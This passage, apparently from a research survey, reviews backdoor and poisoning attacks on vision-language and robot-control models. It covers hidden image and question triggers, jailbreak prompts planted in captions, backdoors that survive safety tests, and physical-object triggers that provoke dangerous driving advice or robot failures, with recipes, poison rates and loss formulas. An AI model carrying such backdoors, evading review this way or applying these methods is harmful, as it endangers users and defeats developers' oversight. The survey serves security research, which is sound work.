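The vision encoder can hold a backdoor although it produces no text. LLaVA's language model can already refuse, so the encoder only has to turn a patched image into features that lead to a refusal. The encoder also suits perceptual hijack, because it can give any patched image features like those of the *Mona Lisa*. Swapping one word in an otherwise faithful answer depends more on the language model, which may be why the encoder performs worst on that attack. The connector can also hold a backdoor alone, as TrojVLM showed in BLIP-2.

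Tuning with LoRA does not prevent these attacks either. With LoRA applied to the language model and connector, the patch triggered refusals and injections more than 99% of the time and perceptual hijack 93.6% of the time.

An attacker who controls training can target the encoder. BadVision, Liu and Zhang's encoder attack, achieved perceptual hijack 52.7% of the time in the benchmark, less often than ordinary poisoned tuning of the encoder. But it was stealthier, with LLaVA's VQAv2 score falling only from 76.7 to 76.5.

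A backdoor in one model can also spread to another through distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, planted a refusal backdoor in teachers of 7 to 13 billion parameters by poisoning 5% of their tuning images. The encoder and connector stayed frozen, so the backdoor was in the language model. Each student then generated its own answers and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every token. Some of the students' training images contained the trigger, but the training data included no refusals.

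The backdoor spread only above a certain share of triggered images. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA student with a teacher of the same size, the success rate was 0% when 5% of the images had the trigger, 4% at 7.5%, and 99% at 10%. Fu and colleagues explain the jump as a feedback loop. At first, the student almost never writes anything like a refusal, so the teacher has few chances to reinforce one. Once refusals become slightly more likely, the student writes more of them, and the teacher's probabilities reinforce each one. The threshold varied between models. With the trigger in 5% of the images, four of the six teacher–student pairs showed no sign of the backdoor, but the students in the other two refused 72% and 97% of the time.

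## Backdoors that leave images, captions or answers looking natural

Most of the backdoors described so far leave a sign that a careful person could notice: a noise square in the photograph, a nonsense word in the question, a caption that doesn't fit its image, or the same sentence in every triggered answer. Newer attacks hide one or more of these signs but usually leave another visible, and several require the attacker to control the training.

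### BadSem: a question that contradicts the picture

BadSem's trigger is a mismatch in meaning between the image and the question. In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) show the poisoned model a photograph of a cat in a green tie. The model correctly answers "green" when asked what color tie the cat is wearing, but answers "Bomb" when asked about the dog's tie. Neither the photograph nor the question looks odd alone, so checking them separately would not reveal the trigger.

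To build the poisons, Zhong and colleagues took ordinary image–question pairs and changed a color or an object in the question. In another version, they kept the question and recolored or replaced the object in the image. They kept a mismatch only if at least two of three other VLMs agreed that the picture didn't show what the question mentioned.

The attacker only needs to add data. With 250 poisoned examples and 5,000 clean ones, edited questions triggered the backdoor at least 99% of the time in four models of 2 to 11 billion parameters, and edited images did so 91% to 99% of the time. Ordinary question-answering accuracy was at most 1.5 percentage points lower than in models tuned on clean data alone.

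These success rates overstate how often a single mismatch works, because an image counts as a success if any of several mismatches produces the target word. If five wrong colors each worked half the time, independently, the rate would be $1-0.5^5$, or about 97%. The results also vary in ways the number of poisons doesn't explain. For object swaps in the question, 50 poisons among 5,000 clean examples succeeded 94.9% of the time on Qwen2-VL-7B, but 150 among 3,000 succeeded only 35.9%.

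The models don't seem to learn a general rule about contradictions. After training on wrong colors, wrong objects triggered the backdoor only 1% to 21% of the time, and the reverse test gave similar results. Some models also gave false alarms. With 100 poisoned examples based on recolored images, LLaVA-1.5 output "Bomb" for 6.8% of color questions that matched their pictures. Adding correctly matched color questions to the training data reduced these errors.

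Users can also trigger the backdoor by accident. Zhong and colleagues give the examples of color-blind people and children who call every tablet an iPad. Accidental triggering widens the potential harm, but it also makes the attack easier to discover because the backdoored answer is always the same word, which would stand out just as much to anyone reading the training data.

### FreqDoor: a trigger spread across the image

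FreqDoor, by contrast, leaves the question alone and hides its trigger in the image. Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *FreqDoor*, treat a picture as a sum of waves, from gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. Phase carries most of the information about shapes, so the attack keeps it and changes only some amplitudes:

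$$\tilde A=(1-M)\odot A_c+M\odot\big[(1-\alpha)A_c+\alpha A_s\big]$$

$A_c$ holds the amplitudes of the clean image and $A_s$ those of a second image that supplies the trigger. The mask $M$ is 1 for the frequencies to change and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. With the default $\alpha=0.15$, blending an amplitude of 200 in the clean image with one of 600 in the second gives $0.85\times200+0.15\times600=260$.

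At the default setting, the reported image quality of about 27.7 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of roughly 10 levels out of 255, about twice what Jian and Yang measured for their poisons. The change may still be hard to see, because it has no edges and resembles a slight change in lighting. The trigger depends mostly on low frequencies. In a model with the backdoor, changing only the low frequencies triggered it 50% to 56% of the time, while changing only middle or high frequencies did so at most 4% of the time.

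The attacker trains the connector on data that is 40% poisoned and adds a loss term like TrojVLM's to keep the sentences coherent. The backdoor inserts a fixed text into the answer. On Flickr8k captions, it succeeded 99.6% of the time with BLIP-2, 99.8% with InstructBLIP and 98.4% with a version of LLaVA. On the more varied COCO photographs, the rates were 89.3%, 83.6% and 54.5%, respectively.

Prodhan and colleagues measure quality by comparing the same poisoned model's captions for triggered and untriggered images, which doesn't show how much the poisoning itself lowers quality. On Flickr8k, after they removed the inserted text, the trigger lowered BLIP-2's score on the caption measure METEOR only from 0.54 to 0.52, but InstructBLIP's from 0.60 to 0.51.

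### Why a wave pattern failed in one test and worked in others

*BackdoorVLM* found that a regular wave pattern, SIG, made a weak trigger, and suggested that VLMs may resist frequency-based triggers. FreqDoor's results seem to contradict this, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect. *TokenSwap* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), whose experiment falls between these two, used the same type of wave as *BackdoorVLM* to make BLIP-2 reverse who does what to whom in a caption.

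| | *BackdoorVLM* | *TokenSwap* | *FreqDoor* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Regular wave | Regular wave | Amplitudes from another image |
| Poisoned share | About 1% (200 examples) | Up to half | 40% |
| Parts trained | Language model and connector | Connector | Connector |
| Loss | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary plus a term for meaning |
| Success rate | 0–25% | 69.5% | 54.5–99.8% |

The wave therefore works without FreqDoor's loss or more elaborate trigger, even for a goal that is harder to learn than a fixed sentence. The number of poisons most likely explains the difference. The plain patch in *BackdoorVLM* likewise needed more than 200 poisons to work. Training only the connector could also matter, as could the choice of model.

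So VLMs don't seem to resist frequency-based triggers in general, but such triggers may need many poisoned examples. Someone who publishes a finished model can poison 40% of its training data, but that is usually impossible for someone who slips examples into a large public dataset. Testing FreqDoor's trigger with 200 poisoned examples and an ordinary loss would show whether the second kind of attacker could use it.

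### CBV: the original caption and a redrawn image

The poisoned samples in FreqDoor and BadSem have false or irrelevant answers. CBV changes only the image and keeps the dataset's original text word for word. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) calls Shadowcast dirty-label because its attacker writes new captions, even though those captions are truthful.

In the main experiment, the trigger makes the model describe people as dogs. The attack has four steps:

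1. Compute one faint perturbation that makes CLIP's features for almost any image fit the correct description less well. This perturbation is the trigger.
2. Add it to a picture of the original concept, here people.
3. Take another image from the dataset and use an image classifier to find the regions that matter most for recognizing its subject.
4. Redraw those regions with a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step, and steer it towards the features of the triggered picture.

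Normally, each denoising step follows a direction $s_\theta$ that makes the image look more natural. CBV adds two more directions:

$$s'_\theta=s_\theta+\lambda_I\nabla S_I+\lambda_T\nabla S_T$$

$S_I$ measures how similar the new image's features are to those of the triggered picture, and $S_T$ measures how similar they are to that picture's text. The two $\lambda$ values weight these similarities. The redrawn images presumably show dogs, since otherwise their truthful captions would not teach the swap. The model then learns to associate "dog" with the features of triggered people, much as Shadowcast makes a model associate "Biden" with the features of Trump.

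The attacker needs only CLIP and Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and has no control over training. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded on 84% to 88% of triggered images in captioning tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-v2, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InstructBLIP-7B. With 2% poisoned, it succeeded on 60% for LLaVA. Question-answering accuracy dropped by 1 to 3.4 percentage points, and LLaVA's caption score (CIDEr) fell from 131 to 121.

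The success on Qwen2.5-VL is notable because its encoder is not CLIP. CBV doesn't limit how much each pixel may change inside the redrawn regions, so it can change an image's meaning more than a budget of 8/255 allows. Those larger changes may carry over better to other encoders. Guo and colleagues judge the results natural by eye and print examples, but they report no test of whether people could pick out the poisons.

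Their measure of success is also loose, because it counts any answer containing the word "dog". "Two people walking a dog" would count, even though it still mentions the people. They also give no rate for an unpoisoned model shown the same triggered images. But five older clean-label attacks scored only 5% to 15% on the same measure, which suggests that stray mentions of dogs account for at most a small part of CBV's result.

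### Phantasia: the answer to a different question

A fixed output can expose a backdoor even when its trigger is invisible. In *Phantasia*, Tran and Nguyen (2026) adapted a text filter that removes words that don't fit their sentence. The filter cut TrojVLM's success rate from 98.2% to 1.8%. Their own attack avoids fixed strings by making the model answer a hidden question the attacker chose, so the answer changes with the picture and reads like normal text.

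Tran and Nguyen illustrate the danger with a hypothetical driving system. When asked for the closest object, the model names the second closest. The answer fits the scene but could lead to a crash. In the main experiments, the hidden question is a request for the most prominent colors in the image, or for an advertising slogan in place of a caption.

The attacker controls the whole training process and starts with two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher is trained on images containing the trigger, paired with the hidden question, and learns to answer that question. The student gets the same images with the user's question but is trained to give the teacher's kind of answer. Extra loss terms train the student to attend to the same parts of the image as the teacher and assign similar probabilities to each word. Half of the training examples are poisoned, and the trigger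 is faint random noise.

Phantasia's success rates measure how closely the output resembles a reference answer that LLaVA wrote to the hidden question. With BLIP, an early VLM, they were 20.4% on Flickr8k captions, 55.2% on VQAv2 and 73.1% on OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge. BLIP-2 scored 11.3% on Flickr8k and 68.5% on OK-VQA, while LLaVA scored 14.0% and 43.1%. The low caption scores may understate the attack's success, because two good slogans for the same picture can share few words or ideas. Phantasia scored 100% on captions by a different measure, based only on whether the output carries out the attacker's task.

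Ordinary training on the same kind of poisoned pairs, without a teacher, reached 72.7% on OK-VQA, almost the same as Phantasia. The danger therefore seems to come mainly from the data, and an attacker who can't alter the training might achieve much the same effect, though perhaps only with a very high poison rate. Tran and Nguyen's main results compare Phantasia's ordinary performance with that of other backdoored models, not a clean one, so they don't show how much the attack reduces the model's utility.

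Users will also notice a fluent answer that doesn't fit their question. Someone who asks what sport is being played and is told "green and white" will suspect a fault. For the attack to go unnoticed, the hidden question has to closely resemble the user's, as in the driving example.

### TokenSwap: the right things in the wrong relation

TokenSwap changes less of the answer. Each poisoned example pairs an image containing a visible trigger with a caption whose subject and object are swapped. A poisoned LLaVA-1.5-13B described a picture of a woman petting kangaroos as "kangaroos are petting a woman".

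For example, the correct caption might be "a woman is petting kangaroos". The false one is grammatical and names the same woman, animals and action. Four of its five words also occur in the correct caption, so it scores 80% on a metric that counts shared words, such as ROUGE-1. It scores 40% on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both captions, in this case "a woman".

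The experiments show the same pattern on a smaller scale. With the trigger present, BLIP-2's ROUGE-1 score on Flickr8k fell only from 45.5 to 44.1, while its ROUGE-L score fell from 41.7 to 34.7. A developer who checked only whether the captions mentioned the right things could miss the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same kind of swap as in the kangaroo example could reverse the aggressor and the victim in a content-moderation system.

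They argue that VLMs are prone to this error because encoders such as CLIP represent which things are in a picture better than how those things relate. The language model still resists the swap, since it considers the correct order far more probable. TokenSwap therefore gives each swapped word a larger weight in the loss,

$$w=1+a(1-p)^\gamma,$$

where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives that word, and the positive constants $a$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the effect. With $a=4$ and $\gamma=1$, for example, a word with a probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 4.6, and one with a probability of 0.9 gets 1.4.

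This requires control of the training procedure, but ordinary training on the same data also works to some extent. The table gives success rates on Flickr30k captions.

| Model | Ordinary loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 53.1% | 80.5% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 46.1% | 81.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.9% | 85.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.4% | 73.0% |

Caption quality on clean images stayed within about one ROUGE-L point of the unpoisoned model's. As with FreqDoor, the poison rate was high. The default results match those from poisoning 50% of the suitable captions, and poisoning 10% still gave 75% on BLIP-2.

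GPT-4o-mini judged whether the attacks succeeded, using the correct caption and a description of the attack, and agreed with human judges 97.3% of the time. Given neither, it flagged only 15.7% of TokenSwap's outputs, compared with 97% or more for attacks that insert or substitute fixed text. Given the correct caption but no description of the attack, it flagged 57.1% of TokenSwap's outputs. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so current models may detect more of these errors, particularly if they can compare the caption with the image.

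### BadMLLM: a backdoor that waits for a topic

All of these attacks except BadSem require someone to alter the user's image. Yin, Ye and colleagues argue in *Shadow-Activated Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) that this is often unrealistic, because people upload their own photographs and ask their own questions. In their attack, BadMLLM, the backdoor activates when the model's answer begins to discuss a chosen object.

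Their example is a photograph of cows near a road with parked cars. A question about the animals gets a normal answer. When the user asks what else is there, the model mentions "BMW cars" and adds an advertising slogan and a link to a fraudulent website. The cars are in the picture both times, so the trigger is what the answer discusses.

The attacker distributes a finished model and can tune all of it, though BadMLLM changes only the connector and small LoRA matrices in the language model. GPT-4 Vision, OpenAI's image-reading model, writes several questions and answers for each image, with at least one answer about the chosen object and at least one about something else. It then adds the brand and slogan only to the answers about the object. This contrast trains the backdoored model to leave them out of other answers.

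Yin and colleagues found that the model has trouble learning where the slogan belongs, because the slogan has little connection with the words before it. They added a loss term that strengthens the attention between the end of the sentence and the words for the brand and the object. They report that the attack works on five models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP families, while preserving normal behavior elsewhere. Besides cars, they targeted laptops, sandwiches and two lung conditions in chest X-rays. For the lung conditions, the inserted text promotes a drug.

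Anyone who asks about a car can trigger this backdoor without knowing a secret pattern, and the resulting advertisement and link are easy to notice. But the attacker can choose a topic that ordinary tests rarely cover, such as a particular disease, and the people who ask about it may be the most likely to follow the link.

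## Poisoned image–caption pairs that switch off refusals

Poisoning can also stop a VLM from refusing harmful requests. Safety training teaches language models to decline such requests, and a VLM inherits some of these refusals from the language model inside it. *ImgTrojan* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used poisoned captions to make a VLM comply with harmful requests when shown an ordinary picture. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, it is the only one they class as both an attack on safety training and a poisoning attack.

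### A caption that becomes an instruction

A jailbreak prompt is text that users put before a harmful request to stop a model from refusing it, often by asking the model to play a role. ImgTrojan puts this text in the training data instead of the user's message. The attacker replaces the caption in an ordinary image–caption pair with a jailbreak prompt and leaves the image unchanged. The training instruction still asks for a description, so the model learns to write out the prompt when asked to describe that image.

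Using the backdoor takes two turns. In the first, the attacker uploads the picture and asks for a description, and the model outputs the jailbreak prompt. In the second, the attacker makes the harmful request. Because the prompt is part of the conversation, the model tends to follow it as if the user had written it. A filter that checks users' messages for jailbreak prompts misses it because it appears in the model's response.

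The attack depends mostly on the model reciting the poisoned caption before it receives the harmful request, and the image alone adds little. In Tao and colleagues' strongest test, the poisoned LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 83.5% of requests when the attacker first asked it to describe the image, but to only 20.3% when the attacker skipped that step. The rate was 21.6% for the original model and 8.8% for a model tuned on the same data without poisons.

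The trigger is the exact picture from the training data, so only someone who knows which picture to upload can use the backdoor deliberately. Anyone else who happened to upload that picture would get a strange block of instructions instead of a description, and might report it. ImgTrojan mainly helps a user who wants forbidden content, whereas Shadowcast harms people who upload their own photographs.

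### From 92 poisoned images to one

Tao and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B with LoRA on 9,198 images paired with long descriptions by GPT-4V, keeping the vision encoder frozen. In one jailbreak prompt they told the model to play its own opposite, and in another to answer as a fictional character. They used GPT-3.5-turbo to label answers as harmful or not, and its labels matched human ones in 91% of a sample. They also labeled the answers with Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier. The table gives the share of answers labeled harmful by each model, with GPT-3.5-turbo first.

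| Poisoned images | Poison rate | Opposite-role prompt | Fictional-character prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 1% | 83.5% / 44.6% | 28.1% / 23.0% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 61.4% / 60.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 62.5% / 68.0% | 8.3% / 4.0% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 60.0% / 80.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

(The paper prints these rates as 0.01% down to 0.0001%, but the values are fractions, not percentages.)

A single poisoned image was enough for the attack to work with one prompt, but it had no effect with the other. The small number makes sense because the backdoor only has to work for that same image. It is unclear how the number of poisons affects success. With the opposite-role prompt, fewer poisons gave a lower success rate according to GPT-3.5-turbo but a higher one according to Llama Guard. The rates also don't apply to harmful requests in general, because Tao and colleagues kept only requests that at least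 one existing method could get an unpoisoned model to answer.

The researchers expected a typed jailbreak prompt to set the upper limit, since the picture only stands in for it. But typing the opposite-role prompt into the original model worked 48.6% of the time, far below the picture's 83.5% in the poisoned model. They suggest that an interaction between image and text explains the gap. A simpler explanation is that tuning on the prompt made the model more likely to comply with it in any form, because typing the same prompt into the poisoned model worked 81.2% of the time. The poisoning did not weaken refusals across the board, since the other prompt's success rate when typed fell from 69.2% in the original model to 12.2% in the same poisoned model.

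Ordinary performance hardly changed. On 1,000 questions from VQAv2, the model with 92 poisons scored 44.6, and the model tuned without poisons scored 43.9.

The attack was weaker on other models. With nine poisoned examples, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA gave harmful answers to at most 27.3% of requests, up from 10.6%. Qwen-VL-Chat, with 1% of its data poisoned, reached 30.1%, up from 11.3%. Tao and colleagues suspect that Qwen's chat format makes it less vulnerable, because special markers show which text came from the user and which from the model. If so, the two-turn version should also be less effective on newer models that mark turns.

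### Which trained parts mattered

Tao and colleagues repeated the 92-image attack while training only one part of the model at a time, to find where the link between picture and prompt forms.

| Part trained | Opposite-role prompt | Fictional-character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Connector only | 22.3% | 8.8% |
| First four layers of the language model | 44.7% | 14.3% |
| Middle four layers | 65.2% | 62.7% |
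| Last four layers | 44.9% | 31.6% |
| Connector and whole language model | 83.5% | 28.1% |

Training only the connector achieved little, which makes sense when the model has to recite a specific paragraph. For the fictional-character prompt, training only the middle four layers worked more than twice as well as training everything.

Training only the vision encoder can implant a jailbreak backdoor whose poisoned responses simply comply with the request, just as it can implant a refusal backdoor. In *BackdoorVLM*, training only LLaVA's vision encoder, with a patch trigger and a 5% poisoning rate, made the model comply with 97.1% of triggered harmful requests, the same rate as training only the language model.

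### Similarity filters and later clean tuning

ImgTrojan pairs images with jailbreak prompts that don't describe them. A common automatic filter uses CLIP to score how well each caption fits its image and discards pairs that score below 0.3, but Tao and colleagues report that 78% of their poisoned pairs would pass.

But that test used different captions from those that produced the 83.5% result. Each consisted of the jailbreak prompt followed by the image's original description, so the similarity score fell by only 0.028 on average. Poisons in this form had success rates of only 17.1% and 3.7% for the two prompts. Putting the description first raised the rates to 48.6% and 22.0%. The test therefore doesn't show that the most effective captions, which contain no description, would pass the filter. A person reading the data would also notice the same odd instructions under 92 unrelated pictures.

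Tao and colleagues make a sounder argument about scale. If a filter catches each poison with 99% probability, independently, the chance that at least one of 100 survives is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

One survivor may be enough, and the attacker can find it by trying all 100 pictures on the finished model.

They also took the model tuned with 92 poisons and tuned it again on 10,000 clean instruction examples. They concluded that the backdoor is hard to erase, but their results are more mixed. With the opposite-role prompt, the attack's success rate fell from 83.5% to 20.3%, about the level of the original LLaVA. With the fictional-character prompt, it rose from 28.1% to 39.6%, and from 0.4% to 28.4% when the attacker skipped the description.

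The last increase probably has little to do with the backdoor, because without the first turn the model never recites anything. Tao and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning made the model better at conversation and so less likely to refuse. Giving an unpoisoned model the same extra tuning would show how much of the increase comes from the clean data.

### Why a backdoored model can look safer

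*BackdoorVLM* simplifies ImgTrojan by tying one trigger image directly to compliant answers, with no recited prompt or first turn. The table shows how often the two models complied with harmful requests, without and with the trigger, after tuning on about 200 poisoned examples (1%).

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5-7B, without | LLaVA-1.5-7B, with | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
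| None (before tuning) | 35.6% | – | 7.5% | – |
| One whole image (ImgTrojan) | 0.0% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| One word | 0.0% | 99.7% | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| Blend | 0.0% | 95.4% | 5.6% | 69.0% |
| Patch | 26.1% | 32.3% | 15.4% | 37.2% |
| Wave | 28.2% | 31.0% | 13.3% | 34.6% |

Without the trigger image, the poisoned LLaVA refused every harmful request in the test, including the kinds it had answered before the poisoning. It did so because the benchmark also added the same kind of harmful request to the training data without a trigger, each paired with a response that declines the request and explains why it is unacceptable. LLaVA had previously lacked this safety training. These examples don't count towards the 1% poison rate, so the attacker has to supply more data than that figure suggests.

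The refusals help the attacker by teaching the model to comply only when the trigger is present and by looking like carefully prepared safety data to a reviewer.

The models can't reliably detect the weak triggers, so they comply with some harmful requests whether or not the trigger is present. On Qwen, poisoning with the patch or the wave roughly doubled compliance with requests that lacked the trigger, which a safety test could reveal. A backdoor that works well is therefore harder to find with such a test.

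Suppose a developer tunes LLaVA on the ImgTrojan data and then tests it on a standard set of harmful requests. Compliance drops from 35.6% to zero. The model is now safer on requests without the trigger image, so the new dataset seems to have improved its safety overall. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) point out in *Compositional Unalignment* that a safety benchmark measures only how a model behaves on the prompts in the benchmark. No standard test set would include the attacker's trigger image.

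The exact percentages may be unreliable because *BackdoorVLM* judges success by the opening words of the answer. Its training data gives compliant answers one standard opening and refusals another. An untuned model that complied in different words would count as not complying, so 35.6% and 7.5% may be too low. An answer with the compliant opening could also contain nothing useful, so the test measures willingness to answer more than the harm an answer could do. Still, the contrast between 0% and nearly 100% is too large for the scoring method to explain.

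### Refusals lost without an attacker

VLMs can also stop refusing harmful requests when all the tuning data is harmless. LLaVA-1.5's compliance before the benchmark's tuning is probably a case of this. Almost every response in a visual instruction dataset does what the user asked, so the model sees thousands of examples of complying with requests about images and hardly any of declining them.

*MMAligner* (2026) found that the average refusal rate for harmful requests across four open models was 31.6% lower when the requests included images than when they were text alone. LLaVA and its successor LLaVA-NeXT refused fewer than 5% of the requests with images. A check of their answers indicated that the models still understood what the users wanted. The experiment compared two kinds of input rather than the same model before and after visual tuning, so it doesn't prove that tuning caused the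 whole gap.

Researchers disagree about why the model stops refusing. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old behavior, and says it gets worse when tuning changes more of the parameters. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model still recognizes harmful requests but has acquired a "compliance bias" towards anything that comes with an image.

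Their main experiment supports the second view. They took 2,000 harmless questions about medical images, replaced the answers with a refusal, and mixed them with 5,000 ordinary examples. After a short tuning run on this mixture, LLaVA-1.5-7B's compliance rate on MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests with images, fell from 96.4% to 5.6%. Its accuracy on the ordinary questions in VizWiz stayed at about 55%, so it must still have been able to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones, although nothing in the added data was about safety. If it had simply learned to refuse at the rate in the data, 29%, it would have complied with about 71% of the harmful requests, and its scores on ordinary questions would have dropped sharply. It did become more likely to refuse some requests for image descriptions.

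The share of refusals in the training data seems to matter more than their number. When Wang and colleagues mixed about 13,000 refusals into LLaVA's full instruction data, where they made up 2% of the total, compliance fell only to 58.9%. However, the two experiments also differed in when the refusals appeared in training and in how many parameters were tuned.

These results help explain the drop to zero in *BackdoorVLM*. If refusals of harmless medical questions can restore so much caution, explicit refusals of harmful requests should do at least as well. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. After tuning on refusals to requests to locate things in an image, the model also refused harmful questions more often in ordinary question-and-answer form. Across the models in that work, refusals of harmless requests also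 rose, from 15.3% to 24.7% on one test.

A developer can detect an accidental loss of refusals by running the same harmful requests before and after tuning, and can largely repair it by adding refusals to the tuning data. Neither step works against a backdoor like the one in *BackdoorVLM*, because the poisoned data already includes refusals and the model stops refusing only when the trigger is present.

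Openly harmful tuning data is a separate problem because it can make a model misbehave without any trigger. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, a 10% share of harmful examples substantially damaged the safety alignment of Gemma3-4B, a small open model. Later tuning on harmless data reduced the damage but did not remove it completely. The damage was much greater in tests with images than with text alone, so a developer who tests a VLM only with text could underestimate it.

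## Physical objects as triggers in driving and robot models

When a poisoned model controls a machine, its wrong answers can make the machine move incorrectly. In some systems, a VLM only outputs text, such as "slow down", and conventional software turns it into steering and braking. A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs the movements directly.

### How a robot model learns from demonstrations

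Developers usually start from a VLM and tune it on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task correctly, often while a person controls it remotely. A demonstration has one instruction, such as "put the blue bowl on the empty plate", and a long series of camera images, each paired with the action taken at that moment. For an arm with a gripper, an action is seven numbers. Three give how far the gripper should move along each axis, three give its rotation, and the last sets whether it is open or closed.

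OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, divides the range of each number into 256 intervals and treats every interval as a token. Tuning then uses the same loss as for text, with action tokens in place of words:

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{t=1}^{7}\log p(a_t\mid a_{<t},v,l),$$

where $v$ is the camera image and $l$ the instruction. After each movement the model receives a new image and predicts again. A task can take hundreds of steps, so one poisoned demonstration can supply hundreds of poisoned training examples. LIBERO, the simulated benchmark behind most of these experiments, has 50 demonstrations per task, so a poison rate of 4% means only two demonstrations.

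### Why attackers would use an everyday object

An attacker who uses a noise square or a faint pattern as a trigger has to alter the picture before it reaches the model. Someone without access to the camera feed may still be able to leave a mug on a robot's table or stand by the road with a balloon, and neither would look suspicious.

*BEAT*, which describes an attack on household agents, points out that objects are harder to implant as triggers than text because their appearance varies so much with viewpoint and lighting. The poisoned examples have to show enough of this variety for the model to learn the object rather than one view of it.

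### BadVLMDriver: dangerous advice about a balloon

Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, used image editing to create that variety. Their attack, BadVLMDriver, targets VLMs that are given a view of the road and asked for the safe action. The trigger is a traffic cone, a balloon, a football, a rose or a fire hydrant, and the attacker wants the model to recommend sudden braking or acceleration.

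They started with 3,000 front-camera images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and made each poisoned example in three steps:

1. An image-editing model follows an instruction such as "Add a traffic cone in the street".
2. The unpoisoned VLM looks at the edited image and recommends an action, for example slowing down to keep a safe distance from the cone.
3. A language model rewrites the answer so that the safe action is now to "brake suddenly" or "accelerate suddenly", and leaves the other words alone.

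The attacker is a supplier who tunes the model and passes it on, so this is a training-level attack. The supplier trains on each poisoned example together with its original image and answer, and a factor $\alpha$ weights the poisoned part of the loss. At $\alpha=1/2$, the method amounts to ordinary training on data that is half poisoned.

The table shows how often the models recommended the dangerous action for 1,000 other nuScenes images, after the researchers edited the object into them.

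| Object | LLaVA-1.5, brake | LLaVA-1.5, accelerate | MiniGPT-4, brake | MiniGPT-4, accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 89.3% | 87.6% | 74.2% | 66.8% |
| Balloon | 80.4% | 89.5% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Football | 70.5% | 65.2% | 67.4% | 66.4% |
| Rose | 67.6% | 70.1% | 57.1% | 60.7% |
| Fire hydrant | 65.3% | 57.8% | 65.2% | 64.7% |

The same editing model produced the training and test images, so LLaVA could have learned traces of the editing along with the object. Real photographs are a better test. On 100 photographs of people holding balloons, some taken by the researchers and some from the internet, LLaVA recommended sudden acceleration 92% of the time. It was more likely to miss the trigger in cluttered scenes, such as one full of bicycles.

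Without the paired originals, LLaVA gave the dangerous advice for at least 96% of images that contained no trigger, compared with 0.3% to 3.7% with them, depending on the object and the action. Even these lower rates could expose the backdoor. At 1.1%, the rate for balloons and acceleration, a car that consulted the model once a second would receive the advice about every 90 seconds on an empty road. Standard benchmarks would not reveal this, since accuracy on VQAv2 fell by less than 0.3 points.

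No car took part in any of these tests. They show that a balloon can change what the model writes.

### BadVLA: a robot that fails near a mug

Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *BadVLA*, attacked models that produce actions instead of advice, but tested the attack only in simulation. Their attacker also controls the training and splits it into two stages.

The first stage changes only the perception part of the model. Write $f_{\text{ref}}$ for the original model's features, $f_\theta$ for those of the model being tuned, $x_i$ for a normal input and $x_i'$ for the same input with the trigger. The loss is

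$$\mathcal L=\frac1N\sum_i\|f_\theta(x_i)-f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\|_2^2-\alpha\,\frac1N\sum_i\|f_\theta(x_i')-f_\theta(x_i)\|_2^2.$$

Minimizing the first sum keeps normal features near their original values, and the minus sign pushes triggered features far from theirs. VL-Trojan achieved a similar separation by designing a patch for a frozen encoder. BadVLA changes the encoder instead, so the trigger can be an ordinary object.

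The second stage freezes the perception part and trains the rest on clean demonstrations. The part that chooses actions is never trained on the displaced features, so when the trigger produces them, the robot moves erratically.

On LIBERO, OpenVLA models with this backdoor completed 93% to 100% of tasks when no trigger was in view. They completed at most 5% when a block of pixels, a red mug or a red stick was in view. A patch covering 1% of the image still had a considerable effect, and its position made little difference.

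*BadVLA* also tested a data-only attack, which paired a fixed visual trigger with random actions. The resulting models completed no tasks, with or without the trigger. Later attacks succeeded with data alone, so poisoning a robot model does not require control of the training. This attack probably failed because random actions gave the model no consistent behavior to learn.

### BackdoorVLA: making the robot do a different task

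*AttackVLA*, a benchmark of attacks on robot models, introduced BackdoorVLA, one of these data-only attacks. In each of a few demonstrations, the attacker adds an object to the scene and the phrase "\*magic\*" to the instruction, and replaces the recorded actions with those of a completely different task. The developer then trains on the data with the ordinary loss.

In simulation, the trigger was a popcorn container and the poison rate was 4%. An attack counted as successful only if the robot carried out the attacker's whole task, not if it just abandoned its own.

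| Model | Attacker's task completed, with trigger | Instructed task completed, without trigger |
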